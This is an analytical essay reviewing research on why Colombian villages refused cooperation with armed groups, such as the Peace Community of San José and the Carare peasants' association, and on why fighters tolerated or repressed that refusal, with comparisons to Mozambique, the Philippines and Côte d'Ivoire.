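San Carlos is a municipality in eastern Antioquia with several large hydroelectric plants. According to *San Carlos. Memorias del éxodo en la guerra* (2011), an official history by the Grupo de Memoria Histórica, the municipality suffered 33 massacres in ten years and 156 forced disappearances, and residents completely abandoned 30 of its 74 hamlets. By the late 1990s a paramilitary unit called the Bloque Metro was fighting the FARC for control of San Carlos. Residents who had not fled stayed indoors after dark and avoided their neighbours.

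Paramilitaries were also recruiting at the high school, where some students were already gathering information for them. Some also patrolled the streets at night. In 2000 a student whom Masullo calls Jaider went with five classmates to the local Catholic Church's social ministry and said they wanted to do something about it. They met secretly with the parish and considered an open protest and a candlelit walk around the main square, but decided instead to invite people into the street in the evening to play parcheesi and drink hot chocolate from communal pots. The town's volunteer firefighters helped. Eight to ten people came on the first few evenings, and attendance later grew to 50.

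Anyone who came was breaking the armed groups' dusk-to-dawn curfew. The evenings also kept teenagers away from recruiters and got neighbours talking again when isolation and distrust were leading to more denunciations. One participant described the campaign as "visible and invisible", because people were out in the street but avoided the central square and said nothing against the armed groups. The organisers understood that they were defying the armed groups, and one of them, without prompting, called the campaign civil disobedience in disguise.

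The Church gave the students a fairly safe place to meet, and it also changed their plans. Some organisers told Masullo that they had first thought about resisting recruitment, and that the language of peace came from the Church. The priest insisted that whatever they did should unite the town. Unlike a protest, a shared meal could include even youngsters who had already joined an armed group. As the campaign went on, people began to wear white T-shirts and light candles, as they did at church events. Masullo acknowledges that nobody can know what the students would have done without the Church. But the organisers had little reason to credit someone else with the peace theme if it was their own idea, so their account is good evidence that the Church influenced the campaign.

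### What San Carlos had learned from protest

San Carlos had once been a militant town. In the late 1970s and 1980s its people organised against the hydroelectric projects, and in 1984 they continued a regional strike for several days after every other municipality had stopped. Newspapers called the activists "subversives", a word they also used for guerrillas. Death to Kidnappers, a paramilitary group linked to the drug cartels, began to threaten and kill the movement's leaders. Cinep recorded the killings of 66 social and political activists in the region between January 1988 and October 1991. Masullo found that most of the leaders were dead or gone by the early 1990s, and that residents had concluded that open opposition was too dangerous. Joppaz's organisers avoided any link with the old movement, and one said the campaign "was not about politics".

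Olaya's (2012) history of violence in San Carlos, *Nunca más contra nadie*, describes a revival of civic politics that complicates this account. In 1994 residents, including some who had returned after the earlier killings, founded a movement called Unidos por San Carlos. It ran a candidate for mayor and several lists of council candidates. A sister movement across the region took up the old activists' proposals and soon faced accusations that the guerrillas were behind it. In August 1995 gunmen killed the mayor of San Carlos, and Álvaro Uribe, then governor of Antioquia, wanted to replace him with an army major. Most of the town's political and social groups objected, municipal workers threatened to resign together, and Uribe postponed the appointment. Paramilitaries later destroyed this movement too.

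Only five years before Joppaz, people in San Carlos had openly defied a governor. That was safer than defying gunmen, but they had evidently not given up on confrontation. The massacres that began in 1998 may explain the students' caution better than killings that took place when they were small children. This still fits Masullo's broader point that repression teaches people to hide their opposition. His rating of left-wing influence on Joppaz as "none" fits less well, since the town had plenty of experience of opposition to draw on. Joppaz lacked organisers who had taken part in that opposition and wanted to use the experience.

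### Communists and Catholics in San José

The Communist Party helped the settlers who cleared the forest around San José in the late 1950s and early 1960s, organising them into peasant associations to demand public services. A radical wing of the national peasants' association, ANUC, backed land invasions. As the banana plantations grew, villagers joined the plantation unions' marches and strikes, even if they did not work on the plantations. The guerrillas later radicalised many of these associations and lectured the peasants on revolution.

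A legal left-wing party, the Patriotic Union, grew out of peace talks between the government and the FARC in the 1980s. It won the mayor's office in Apartadó, and the founder of the village of San José ran for the council on its list. In 1991 over 90 percent of San José's voters supported the party, by far its largest share in rural Apartadó.

These organisations had collapsed or gone quiet by 1997, but several of their former members helped to found the Peace Community. One leader, whom Masullo calls Consuelo, said she had learned in the Communist Party how to organise people. The community took its fixed day for communal work from the old peasant associations, and its ideas about fair trade echoed the banana unions' criticism of export capitalism. In San Carlos, by contrast, the organisers were new to politics.

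*Electing Displacement* (Steele, 2011), a study of Apartadó based on voter censuses and election returns, found that a left-wing electorate was not enough to keep people in place. Residents of city neighbourhoods that supported the Patriotic Union were more likely to leave than those in other districts. In the nearby rural communities that supported it, residents were the least likely to leave, despite the exodus from San José. Counterinsurgents tried to drive people out of both places but succeeded only in the city. This is consistent with Masullo's view that political ideas need people to mobilise them, but it is equally consistent with the view that the rural communities were better organised.

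The villagers of San José were mostly Catholic, and they turned to the diocese when they had decided to stay but did not know how to. Leonidas Moreno, a local priest, remembered peasants from La Unión who came to his office to ask where to go. Soldiers had told them to leave within 15 days or the "beheaders" (the paramilitaries) would come for them. Churchmen in the region had been promoting neutral zones and peace communities for a year or two, and the name "peace community" meant having no weapons and taking no side. The diocese and the mayor, Gloria Cuartas, also brought in nuns with food and medicine, and religious organisations that had protected civilians elsewhere.

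A few villagers told Masullo that they had thought about arming themselves but never raised it with anyone. They expected their neighbours to shun them and knew that many residents and important allies would leave. Masullo treats this as evidence that violence had become almost taboo. It is also evidence of a more practical concern, because the village depended on outside support that required a commitment to nonviolence. A person who rejects violence on principle would behave the same way as one who fears losing the food deliveries.

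### The argument about arms in the Carare

When the paramilitaries delivered their ultimatum in early 1987, Josué Vargas, who became the association's first president, thought the villagers of La India should form their own armed group. He had been close to Liberal guerrillas in the civil war of the 1950s. David, another founder, had fought as a guerrilla and was ready to help.

Josué took the idea to Julio, the pastor of the village's Adventist church, and pointed to the self-defence groups in nearby Puerto Boyacá. Julio replied that his people would help but not with weapons, because "the Adventists don't kill". About 35 percent of the village was Adventist. The church had been there since the early 1960s and had organised much of the building of the settlement. Julio had also been the first president of the junta. He told Masullo that he had used the church for years to influence what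 people thought about the war.

Josué knew that noncooperation needed almost everyone to take part, and he dropped the plan. All but one of the ordinary villagers Masullo interviewed, Adventist or not, said they would have rejected armed resistance. The exception was a woman who would have supported it if there had been no other way.

This is Masullo's best evidence about norms, because it shows them constraining Josué, who did not share them. He saw that a third of the village would not follow him. Masullo also argues that the village had the means to fight, since the leaders who favoured arms believed they could organise armed resistance. But they may have doubted that they could win, because a village militia opposed to every side would have had none of the patrons who backed the groups in Puerto Boyacá. The military odds and the pastor's objection were both reasons to refuse without weapons,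 and the interviews cannot fully separate their effects.

The Carare had a left-wing past too. In 1976 a coalition that included the Communist Party won six of the ten council seats in Cimitarra, the nearest town. But these movements were mainly urban, and repression had nearly wiped out the left by the mid-1980s. David said most of those who remained had survived because they were not "into the political thing". He still considered himself a Marxist-Leninist, but he kept his politics out of the association's meetings.

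The association's rules were therefore milder than San José's. Fighters could cross its territory and even spend the night there, as long as they stayed out of members' houses and the association's premises. Its leaders also agreed to ask a commander for an explanation before denouncing an attack in public, and they kept to this even after the murders of 1990. One of them described the Peace Community, which denounces attacks openly, as "very radical".

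### Why some communities take up arms

The argument about arms in La India did not lead to an armed group, so it cannot show what happens where norms permit violence. Jentzsch and Masullo (2022) address this in *Violent or non-violent action?* by comparing the Carare with two communities in Mozambique, where the Frelimo government fought the Renamo rebels from 1976 to 1992. They argue that people choose a form of resistance only if they know from experience how to use it and believe that it works, and if those around them regard it as acceptable.

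Renamo's attacks on the northern district of Mecubúri were worst between 1988 and 1990, and the army had moved its main battalion out of the district. People already knew about militias, which the government had formed after independence. In one village, young men with knives, spears and arrows patrolled at night against thieves. In 1990 residents heard of a healer whose followers, the Naparama, fought Renamo after receiving a plant-based "vaccine" that was supposed to stop bullets. They invited the movement in and formed a unit. The idea was familiar because traditional chiefs had used similar medicine. Local custom also restricted how the Naparama could fight. Members believed the vaccine would fail if they broke its rules, one of which allowed only blades, spears and arrows. Later they could use guns, but only those captured from Renamo and only against its soldiers.

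The Jehovah's Witnesses of Carico, in the neighbouring province, faced the same rebels and did the opposite. Frelimo had detained them there in the 1970s because they would not accept the party's leadership, so they had years of practice in refusing without violence. When Renamo came, they refused to give it food or labour, and after violent incidents they sent delegations to its bases to demand an explanation. The rebels responded with abductions, rape and killings. Many residents fled, but others stayed and continued to refuse its demands.

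The Witnesses knew about the Naparama and could have joined them, so ignorance of armed resistance does not explain their choice. Both communities faced Renamo in contested areas, so differences in the rebels' character or degree of control do not explain it either. However, local officials backed the Naparama and sometimes forced young men to join, whereas the same government had persecuted the Witnesses. This difference may also have affected their choices, since people may be readier to fight when the authorities are on their side.

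For the same reason, the Naparama did not refuse every armed actor, and they worked with the government's local administration to resist Renamo. Of the three communities, only those in the Carare and Carico practised full noncooperation. The comparison is therefore better evidence about why people fight than about why people who reject all sides stay unarmed.

### Are three campaigns enough?

Masullo chose his three campaigns because they took different forms, then developed his theory from them. He acknowledges that campaigns chosen this way can suggest an explanation but not test it, and he calls for systematic tests elsewhere. He also regrets having no Colombian case of armed refusal, which he left out because of the danger and because many founders of such groups were dead or in prison. The Mozambican cases address the lack of an armed case, but Jentzsch and Masullo again chose them for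 their different outcomes. They claim only that experience, norms and leaders together are sufficient to produce a given form of resistance, and allow that other combinations could too.

The interviews took place up to 28 years after the events, so memory is also a problem. Someone who has belonged to a peaceful association for decades will find it easy to say that he would never have carried a gun. Masullo concedes this about the ordinary villagers of La India, and their answers deserve little weight. His defence is more convincing for the leaders, who often told him things they had reason to hide. Communist connections are dangerous to admit in San José, and David did not mention the plan to take up arms the first time he and Masullo spoke. The voting figures for San José do not depend on anyone's memory.

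The objection about organisational capacity is harder to answer. Masullo Jimenez found that all three types of noncooperation need it, and that it usually comes from earlier mobilisation or outside allies. He can therefore say that capacity explains whether a community manages to refuse, while ideas explain how it does so. The comparison between San José and the Carare supports him, since both were well organised and only one declared its refusal without negotiating. But he infers that they were equally capable partly from the fact that both launched demanding campaigns, which is close to assuming the answer. In some places, the ideas and the ability to organise also arrived together. The Communist Party taught the people of San José how to run a meeting while teaching them to oppose the state, and the Adventists organised La India while they preached to it.

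His reply also leaves out the armed groups, which may have been less open to negotiation in Urabá than in the Carare. Jentzsch and Masullo count more than 50 rural communities in Colombia that resisted without violence. A proper test would use old election returns and church records to predict the form of each community's refusal, and then compare communities that faced the same commanders.

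## Why an armed group would tolerate refusal

The armed groups of the Carare could have killed the peasants who came to them by canoe in 1987, but they agreed to leave them out of the war. One explanation is that all rulers depend on the people they rule. Étienne de la Boétie made this argument in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a student in the early 1550s. He asked how whole nations could endure a tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him", and proposed that people stop obeying.

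Gene Sharp (1980), in *Social Power and Political Freedom*, turned this idea into a theory of nonviolent action. He observed that a ruler's own body and mind are no more powerful than anyone else's. The ruler's power comes from administrators, police, money, skills and a general belief in the right to rule, and all of these depend on people's cooperation. The ruler weakens roughly in proportion to how much cooperation people withdraw, and if they can keep withholding it despite punishment, the regime is near its end.

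But a ruler may need the cooperation of only some of his subjects. La Boétie partly recognized this when he wrote that four or five men keep a country in bondage, about six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more owe their positions to the six hundred. He thought these dependents protected a tyrant better than guards did, since more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards. A tyrant who keeps the loyalty of the six thousand can tolerate resentment from many peasants.

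Sharp also accepted that a group's leverage depends partly on how much the ruler needs what it supplies. Brian Martin's sympathetic critique, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), gives the example of workers who walk out of a factory to set up on their own. The company can usually hire others. The general theory is therefore not enough to work out a village's leverage, which depends on what an armed group gets from the village and whether the group could get the same from the next village, a paid outsider or, some day, a machine.

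Guerrillas need the people who live near their camps to keep quiet, and that silence is hard to replace. Urban Reichhold (2025), in *Rebels do not take kindly to criticism*, points out that informing is a more immediate threat to rebels than the slow withdrawal of consent that Sharp had in mind, because a villager who tells the army where they sleep can bring an air strike on them. A community that refuses every armed group has promised never to inform. By promising this, the community gives up its most dangerous threat, but the promise is also the most valuable thing it can offer the guerrillas. The promise is worth much less to soldiers, who are looking for informers.

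### A commander's calculation

Arjona argues that an armed group will usually leave a village's own authorities in place if it expects the villagers to unite to resist broad rule. She doesn't express this as a formula, so the inequality below only illustrates her reasoning, using invented numbers.

Let broad rule over a village (rebelocracy) be worth V_R to the group, and limited rule (aliocracy) be worth V_A. If the group attempts broad rule, there is a chance q that the villagers will resist collectively, which would cost it C. Limited rule provokes no such resistance. Attempting broad rule is then worth V_R − qC on average, and the group settles for limited rule when that is less than V_A. Rearranged, the condition is:

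q × C > V_R − V_A

Suppose V_R is 10, V_A is 6 and C is 12. Broad rule would bring the group 4 more than limited rule. If the chance of resistance, q, is one in four, the expected loss from resistance is 3, so the group chooses broad rule. If q is one in two, the expected loss is 6, so the group chooses limited rule. The switch happens when q passes 4/12, or one third.

Institutions that people accept and obey raise q. *Migrate, Cooperate, or Resist*, a study of civilians' choices in the Colombian war, similarly treats rebels and civilians as bargaining parties and predicts that strong community organisations will win better terms. But organisation cannot raise q above 1, so a group that would lose less than 4 from resistance will impose broad rule even on a village that is certain to resist.

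The inequality also shows why a peace community asks so much of an armed group. Under limited rule, the group still gets taxes and obedience on matters of public order. If a village that refuses everything is worth only 1 to the group, broad rule would bring an extra 9, and the group would hold back only if it thought the chance of resistance was above three quarters. The village can narrow the gap by convincing the commander that his enemies will get nothing from it either, because keeping a rival out has some value to him.

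### What resistance would cost

Arjona lists the disadvantages to an armed group only in the extreme case, in which it kills most of a community. The survivors would be unlikely to help it voluntarily, so it would have less chance of controlling the area later. The state might respond forcefully, and the group might lose support elsewhere. Resistance also harms the group when its response stops well short of a massacre. A commander misses warnings about army patrols, has to bring food from further away, and has to guard roads and search houses with fighters he needs at the front.

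How much this matters depends on the group. The FARC claimed to fight for the poor, so it had a reputation to protect. According to Reichhold, its leaders publicly apologised as early as 1987 for violence against indigenous leaders and recognised indigenous people's right to their own institutions. In 2002 a FARC attack killed 119 civilians in a rural part of Chocó, and Arjona notes that the unit responsible issued a statement lamenting it. Statements are easy to issue, so this one shows that the commanders cared how the attack looked, but not that the attack lost them recruits or money.

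Fear of the state's reaction restrains only groups the state is willing to fight. Arjona thinks the government would probably have responded very harshly if the FARC had killed the four hundred Indigenous Guards who came to free the mayor of Toribío. The paramilitaries around San José had much less to fear, because soldiers often worked with them.

### Why fighters gave way in three peace territories

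Most research relies on what villagers remember. Mouly, Hernández Delgado and Garrido (2019), in *Armed Actors' Responses to Civilian Demands in Three Colombian Peace Territories*, also asked current and former fighters why they had complied. The three places were Samaniego, the Carare association's area and Las Mercedes, a rural district near the Venezuelan border. The researchers found that armed groups weighed political, security, economic and moral considerations, and responded according to how much they relied on civilians in each respect.

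Peace Science Digest's summary of the study reports that economic needs such as taxes, coca and food often mattered less than the others. Security mattered partly because fighters mixed with civilians for protection, so a whole community's threat to leave could worry them. The same threat would have been useless in Urabá, where the paramilitaries wanted the peasants gone. Some fighters had relatives and friends in the villages, and some cared about their movement's ideals. Villagers appealed to those ideals with what Kaplan calls "rhetorical traps", reminding a commander what his group claimed to stand for and then pointing out what his men were doing.

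*No a la guerra* (Mouly and Garrido, 2018) draws on more than 100 interviews to describe how this worked in two of the territories. In 1997 the ELN kidnapped Manuel Cuéllar, a candidate for mayor of Samaniego, and forced him to withdraw. Residents organised to demand his release and his return to the ballot, then turned out in large numbers to elect him. When Samaniego declared itself a territory of peace the next year, the ELN issued a statement accepting it. Harold Montúfar became mayor in 2004. Before his election, several armed groups detained him to ask about the local peace pact he was proposing, and he used these occasions to explain it.

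The ELN conceded less when its military position was at stake. In 2008 the army opened a base in Samaniego and began advancing towards the guerrillas' mountain strongholds. The guerrillas mined the main roads, which trapped residents for months. After negotiations, the ELN let residents leave at certain hours and allowed them two mobile phones, so that they could call the guerrillas in an emergency and get out unharmed. Some of the mines were cleared only later.

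Las Mercedes lost most of what it had won. In 2005 nine residents who called themselves Amigos por la Paz (Friends for Peace) persuaded their neighbours to endorse a declaration that they would not finance any side or willingly lend it vehicles. When guerrillas came to use some residents' motorcycles, the leaders stopped them with the community's support, and the guerrillas later apologised. But a change of FARC commander cut off the residents' communication with the group. At the end of 2007, two residents were murdered in the middle of the town amid rumours that they were helping paramilitaries, and a third person left the country. Many people blamed the victims' activities, support for the Amigos collapsed, and the town went back to following the FARC's rules.

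Two murders had far fewer drawbacks for an armed group than a massacre, and the town's reaction showed that it would not unite in response. The inequality treats q as fixed, but a group can lower q by killing a few carefully chosen people if their neighbours then withdraw. Mouly and Garrido's interviewees thought the town's divisions were the deeper cause of the decline. Communication was also poor. Only five of the district's 47 hamlets had a mobile signal in 2015, and people sent handwritten notes, which led to rumours. The Carare association, which was better organised, survived the murder of its president.

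A former FARC commander told Mouly and Garrido that his organisation respected peace initiatives like this one. But the FARC dominated Las Mercedes when the two residents died, and fighters have good reason to remember themselves as principled, so such testimony needs checking against events. All three territories also won at least temporary compliance from armed groups, so the interviews are better evidence of what fighters considered when they gave way than of how often they did so.

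### Large and small demands in Caquetá

Reichhold deliberately chose a place where resistance was unlikely to succeed. In much of rural Caquetá, the FARC had no armed rival except the state, and many people supported the FARC. In 2017 he interviewed 76 civilians there and spent two weeks in a FARC camp, shortly before the group handed over its weapons. His theory is that an armed group's response depends on the size of the demand, the strength of the civilians and the strength of the group.

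Small demands often succeeded. After national peace talks broke down in 2002, a new FARC unit arrived in the village of Campo Hermoso and killed several people within weeks, accusing most of them of spying. The local commander would not listen, so a delegation including the junta's president travelled to the FARC's central command to complain. The FARC removed the unit. Elsewhere, a militia member refused to let the Red Cross build a hostel for pupils who lived too far from school to travel every day. A teacher took photographs of children asleep on a concrete floor to his superior, the front commander, who gave permission.

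Many of the people who won such concessions had friends, relatives or former comrades in the FARC, or belonged to juntas that it supported. Punishing them would have angered the group's own followers. A village that keeps its distance from every armed group has fewer such ties, although in Samaniego fighters' family ties survived a declaration of neutrality.

These successes are weaker evidence of civilian power than they seem, because the villagers asked for things the FARC's leaders had little reason to refuse. The FARC did not oppose public schooling. It had also decided in the mid-1990s that front commanders needed approval from above before executing anyone, so the people of Campo Hermoso were in effect asking the leadership to control its own men. Reichhold counts a demand as easier to accept when it matches the leaders' interests, which is close to a truism.

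The FARC responded with force when civilians interfered with its strategy. In 1996 it ordered people to join a march against the government's aerial spraying of coca, and threatened to seize the property of anyone who stayed at home. One man thought he should be exempt because two of his children had died in army custody during a protest march he led in 1985. The president of his junta told him that everyone had to go, "dead or alive". Between 1990 and 2010 the FARC killed 36 politicians in Caquetá who had defied a boycott by standing for election or had refused to resign. In April 2005 it ordered the 13 councillors of one municipality, Puerto Rico, to resign or die. They stayed in office, and a month later the FARC killed six of them.

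The mayor of Toribío had disobeyed a similar, equally demanding order the year before and survived. The mayor had the Indigenous Guard, while the councillors of Puerto Rico had no comparable organisation behind them. This suggests that civilians' strength can matter even when they reject a group's authority outright. Reichhold also argues that killing town politicians with no personal ties to the FARC did its reputation less harm. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Caquetá was then at the centre of the army's largest offensive of the war, and attacks on elected officials helped the FARC show that the government could not protect even the towns it held.

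Reichhold acknowledges that one episode fits the theory badly. Before the 2006 congressional elections, the FARC presented its preferred candidate at a meeting in the village of Remolinos del Caguán, and the audience clapped loudly. Fewer than a quarter of the villagers then voted for the candidate, and most chose an open opponent of the FARC. Nothing happened to them, although they were unorganised and had challenged a strong armed group. The ballot was secret, so the FARC could not tell whom to punish. Punishing everyone would have revealed its unpopularity in its own stronghold and driven out the people it hid among.

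A peace community gives up that anonymity when it puts up signboards and issues membership cards. It also makes the kind of demand that armed groups are least likely to accept. In a dissertation that uses game theory to model how civilians and combatants interact, Ortega Poveda likewise predicts that rebels will repress radical resistance more often than moderate protest. The dissertation classes protests as moderate and organised self-protection as radical, even when it is unarmed.

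### Foreign witnesses

A village that has no leverage over an armed group can look for allies who have some. The peace researcher Johan Galtung called this the "great chain of nonviolence". According to civilresistance.info, a guide to the literature on the subject, the concept addresses the social and psychological distance between oppressors and the people they oppress. A colonel may not care what a peasant thinks of him, but he cares what his superiors think, and they care about the foreign governments that help pay for the war, which in Colombia mainly meant the United States.

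Accompaniment brings part of this chain into the village. Unarmed foreign volunteers live or travel with people under threat, so any attack would have witnesses who can reach embassies and the press. New Tactics' *Protecting and Encouraging Endangered Human Rights Activists*, a sympathetic account of Peace Brigades International, says accompaniment is meant to raise the stakes of an attack and also gives local organisations more confidence to operate. Witnesses raise C in the inequality because they make an attack more likely to damage the group's reputation and provoke a reaction from the state. The added confidence may also raise q.

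There is some evidence that outside attention works this way. In the mountains of Samaniego, foreign and Colombian organisations helped residents set up a human rights committee. One resident told Mouly and Garrido that when soldiers or police wrongly detained someone, the committee called its contacts and the authorities let the person go. Residents of El Bagre said that armed groups kept away during Red Cross visits. Both accounts come from people who valued the help, and neither shows what would have happened without it.

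There is more systematic evidence on aid, another kind of outside involvement. *Foreign aid for peace and civilian victimisation* (Amaya Panche, 2025) compared how violence against civilians changed over time in Colombian municipalities with and without European Union peace projects. The projects reduced violence, which Amaya Panche attributes to stronger civilian organisation and greater visibility of violence. This makes it more plausible that accompaniment, which also relies on visibility, protects civilians. But an aid project brings money, training and officials as well as witnesses, so the study doesn't show how much two volunteers in a village would achieve alone.

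San José is the obvious case against accompaniment. Peace Brigades International has accompanied the community since 1997, according to the Better Evidence Project, which also records many attacks on peace communities. Soldiers and paramilitaries committed the 2005 massacre despite years of international attention. A few volunteers cannot be everywhere, and attackers can wait until they leave. Still, the volunteers go where the danger is greatest, and more people might have died without them.

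Witnesses probably restrain a national army more than a group that already expects foreign governments to treat it as criminal. This is consistent with Mouly and Garrido's finding that the committee's support in Samaniego strengthened residents' position most with state forces. Accompaniment can therefore fail if soldiers leave the killing to paramilitaries and deny any connection with them.

Outsiders may also leave when a community needs them most. After the murders in Las Mercedes, the organisations that had supported the Amigos cut back their work there until national peace talks began in 2012. Arias Lopez and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Community Self-Protection in Colombia* that people in marginal areas invented many forms of protection themselves. A village can still use these after outside organisations leave.

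### When tolerance ends

A commander who expects to retreat next month has little reason to protect a village's future cooperation, and little use for broad or limited rule. He wants food, guides and the names of informers immediately, so he may not face the choice the inequality describes.

But a group that is about to leave the war may become more tolerant. A paramilitary unit, the Bloque Libertadores del Sur, accepted Samaniego's peace pact in 2004 while it was negotiating its demobilisation. By then it had little to gain from ruling the town, and a record of good behaviour could have helped it in the talks. Its consent is therefore weak evidence of what a paramilitary group would accept in the middle of a campaign.

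Rival groups usually make restraint harder. In Samaniego, violence increased and civilians had more difficulty when the paramilitaries arrived in the early 2000s, and again when the FARC and the ELN fought each other from 2007 to 2009. Mouly and Garrido cite earlier research on peace zones, which found that each side may think a community's resistance is helping its enemy.

Competition can also give civilians an advantage. Reichhold notes that many documented successes come from contested areas, where a group that mistreats people may push them towards its rival. The Carare association made its agreements in a contested area. Reichhold therefore expects weaker groups to be unpredictable, sometimes conceding, sometimes ignoring people and sometimes killing them. Whether a group tolerates refusal probably depends largely on whether it believes that the other groups are being refused too.

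Broad rule is worth more to an armed group where the land is strategic. Suppose a road through the village in the earlier example becomes the group's main supply route, so that V_R rises from 10 to 20 while V_A stays at 6. The difference is now 14, more than the 12 the group would lose through resistance, so it will impose broad rule even if it is certain that every villager will resist. Something like this happened around Toribío as the FARC's attacks there increased. Arjona quotes an analyst who wrote in 2005 that whoever dominated the surrounding mountains would determine the course of the war. The indigenous movement kept resisting, but its organisation no longer did much to restrain the FARC.

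Income from drugs and mines has a less certain effect. It makes a place more valuable to armed groups and can free them from depending on villagers' food and taxes. But growing coca and mining gold both require workers. If these are local people who could stop work together, a group that depends on the trade has a reason to keep them content. If the group can bring in labourers from elsewhere, or only wants to move cocaine through the area, the villagers are just an obstacle. Drug money alone does not decide the outcome, since Samaniego and Las Mercedes both grew coca and lay on trafficking routes, but only one kept its movement going.

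Outside funding can free an armed group from relying on local people for food, but not from relying on them in other ways. A group with a rich patron can buy its rice in the city, so a village's refusal to feed it is only a minor inconvenience. Reichhold cites the political scientist Michael Rubin's point that even well-financed rebels still need civilians to move and hide in contested territory. The paramilitaries in Urabá had rich sponsors and frequent help from the army, so they needed neither the food nor the silence of the people of San José.

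## Whether refusal protects a community

The Peace Community of San José still elects its own council and farms its own land, although armed groups have killed many of its members since 1997. Whether refusal protected it depends on what counts as protection. Researchers may count killings, displaced families, or recruited teenagers. Residents may care just as much about whether they still make their own decisions or whether the community still exists. A family that left San José for Medellín in 1997 lost its farm and neighbours but was probably safer than one that stayed.

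Many former FARC fighters have made the opposite choice, becoming less visible to stay safer. González Perafán and Restrepo (2026), in *Balance de protección a la población civil*, an assessment for Indepaz, count the killings of people who laid down their arms under the 2016 peace accord. The average fell from 69 a year under President Iván Duque (2018–2022) to 42 under his successor, Gustavo Petro. But they caution that many former fighters had also moved away, kept a low profile or withdrawn from organisations that made them visible. This may have kept some of them alive, but it weakened their organisations.

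Displacement figures can also mislead. In the first half of 2026, armed groups and fighting forced 14,383 Colombians from their homes and confined another 64,787 to their own territories, where threats, combat or landmines kept them from moving around. A confined village adds nothing to the displacement count, so staying put is a success only if people could have left. Recruitment is even harder to count because many families are afraid to report it.

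Killings probably deserve the most weight, because people have to survive to benefit from anything else. But counting only killings would make a village look safe after threats had driven everyone out.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Researchers mostly study communities that lasted long enough for outsiders such as priests, journalists or doctoral students to notice them. A hamlet that declared itself neutral and broke up two weeks later may have left no record. If this happened often, the known cases make refusal look safer than it is.

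The timing of refusal also makes its effect hard to measure. Masullo found that people came to want noncooperation after a sudden rise in violence. Violence often falls after a peak whatever people do, so if it is lower in the year after a declaration than in the year before, the declaration may not be the cause. Comparing a village that refused with a quiet one elsewhere has the opposite effect. It makes refusal look dangerous, even though the danger came first and led people to refuse.

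Well-organised places also differ from others in ways that affect violence. Cauca has the Indigenous Guard and one of the strongest indigenous movements in Colombia. According to González Perafán and Restrepo, it is also one of the two departments with the most killings of community leaders since the peace accord. Armed groups fight over Cauca for its drug routes and mountains, so the high number of killings does not show that organisation gets people killed. Conversely, an armed group may leave an organised village alone because there is little there to fight over.

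Refusal can also make a village safer by shifting violence to its neighbours. Suppose two villages would each have lost ten people, but one refuses to cooperate and the armed group moves its operations to the other. The village that refused loses six people and the other loses fourteen. A researcher who compared them would find eight fewer deaths in the village that refused, although the total is still twenty.

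Refusal may shift the danger onto a few people within the village. If an armed group kills five council members instead of twenty ordinary residents, fewer people die, but the community loses the people who organised it. It may collapse two years later, after the study has ended. A study would need to count both total deaths and leaders' deaths to detect the lives saved as well as the damage to the organisation.

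A sound comparison would start with a list of communities that tried to refuse, including those that soon gave up. It would match each one with a place that had faced the same armed units and similar violence before the refusal. Researchers would trace people who left, count deaths in the surrounding hamlets, and record leaders' deaths separately. They could not ethically assign villages at random to defy armed groups, so some doubt would remain about hidden differences between the matched places. Kaplan's comparison of the Carare with its neighbours meets some of these requirements, but it covers only one association.

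Chance can also hide a real effect, because killings are rare in any one village. Suppose similar villages lose an average of two people a year and refusal cuts this by a quarter, to one and a half. If each killing were independent, a researcher would need to follow about 110 refusing villages and 110 others for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Massacres kill several people at once, so the number needed is higher. The 50 or more Colombian communities that Jentzsch and Masullo counted may therefore be too few. Following them for several years would help, but adding communities would help more.

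### Close-knit villages in the Philippines

The largest test outside Colombia is *Rebel Territorial Control, Governance, and Political Accountability in Civil War* (Rubin 2018), which covers 12,472 villages in 569 municipalities in the Philippines. The New People's Army, the armed wing of the Communist Party of the Philippines, has fought the government there since 1969. The study measures who controlled each village, not how many of its people died. It uses army intelligence ratings from 2011 to 2014 to measure rebel control, and a household census to measure how well family ties connected each village.

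On average, rebels were more likely to be influential in close-knit villages. A one-standard-deviation increase in Rubin's measure of cohesion raised the odds of rebel influence by about 15 percent, with a margin of error from 6 to 25 percent. The absolute change is small because the army reported rebel influence in only 2.27 percent of cases, where a case is one village in one year. Raising those odds by 15 percent would bring the figure to about 2.6 percent.

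Rubin's explanation, summarised in *Rebel Territorial Control and Civilian Collective Action in Civil War* (2018), is that a cohesive village can supply rebels with information and food efficiently, but can also insist on protection and services in return. Rebels can meet these demands with few resources where the state does little. Where the state already provides decent services, villagers ask for more than the rebels can offer, so the rebels stay away.

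The results broadly fit this explanation. In the half of municipalities with worse local government, close-knit villages were more likely to be under rebel influence. In the better-governed half, cohesion made no difference or was associated with less rebel influence. Cohesion was associated with more rebel influence in 2011 and 2012, but by 2014, after the government had extended services into remote areas, the relationship had reversed across most villages.

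This finding qualifies the Colombian argument that organisation helps people keep armed groups out. Cohesive villagers may prefer to invite a group in on good terms, especially if the state has never done much for them. But the finding is not evidence against noncooperation, because Rubin did not measure whether villages refused anything.

His measures have weaknesses too. The census dates from 2008 to 2010, but the rebels reached parts of eastern Mindanao, in the south, in the late 1970s and 1980s, so years of war could have altered the family ties he measured. Rubin therefore also drew on interviews with leaders in 75 randomly selected villages there, where tribal institutions were much older than the insurgency. The army's ratings may also be wrong, because an officer who learns nothing from a close-knit village may rate it as sympathetic to the rebels when its people are only keeping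 quiet.

Rubin also expects rebels to avoid villages that they think will resist. His interviews therefore have the same problem as Arjona's theory, because leaders of the most successful villages may have had no confrontation to describe.

### Bargaining with rebels in Côte d'Ivoire

The Forces Nouvelles, a rebel coalition, took the north of Côte d'Ivoire in 2002 and ruled it for most of the next decade. *Local elites, civil resistance, and the responsiveness of rebel governance* (van Baalen, 2021) compares four areas under the coalition's control to explain why the rebels listened to civilians more in some places than in others. Van Baalen did eight months of fieldwork and combined interviews with archives and existing surveys.

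The rebels were more responsive where local leaders had strong clientelist networks, meaning that many residents depended on them for resources and accepted their authority. Such leaders could mobilize people for or against the rebels. Inkstick's *The Limits of Non Violence Part II*, which summarizes the study, explains that the rebels could threaten these leaders with violence but also needed them to keep order and pass on messages. Civil resistance worked better still where residents and rebels had ethnic and political ties. Van Baalen's dissertation, *Guns and Governance*, reached the same main conclusion with a statistical analysis of 162 rebel-held areas.

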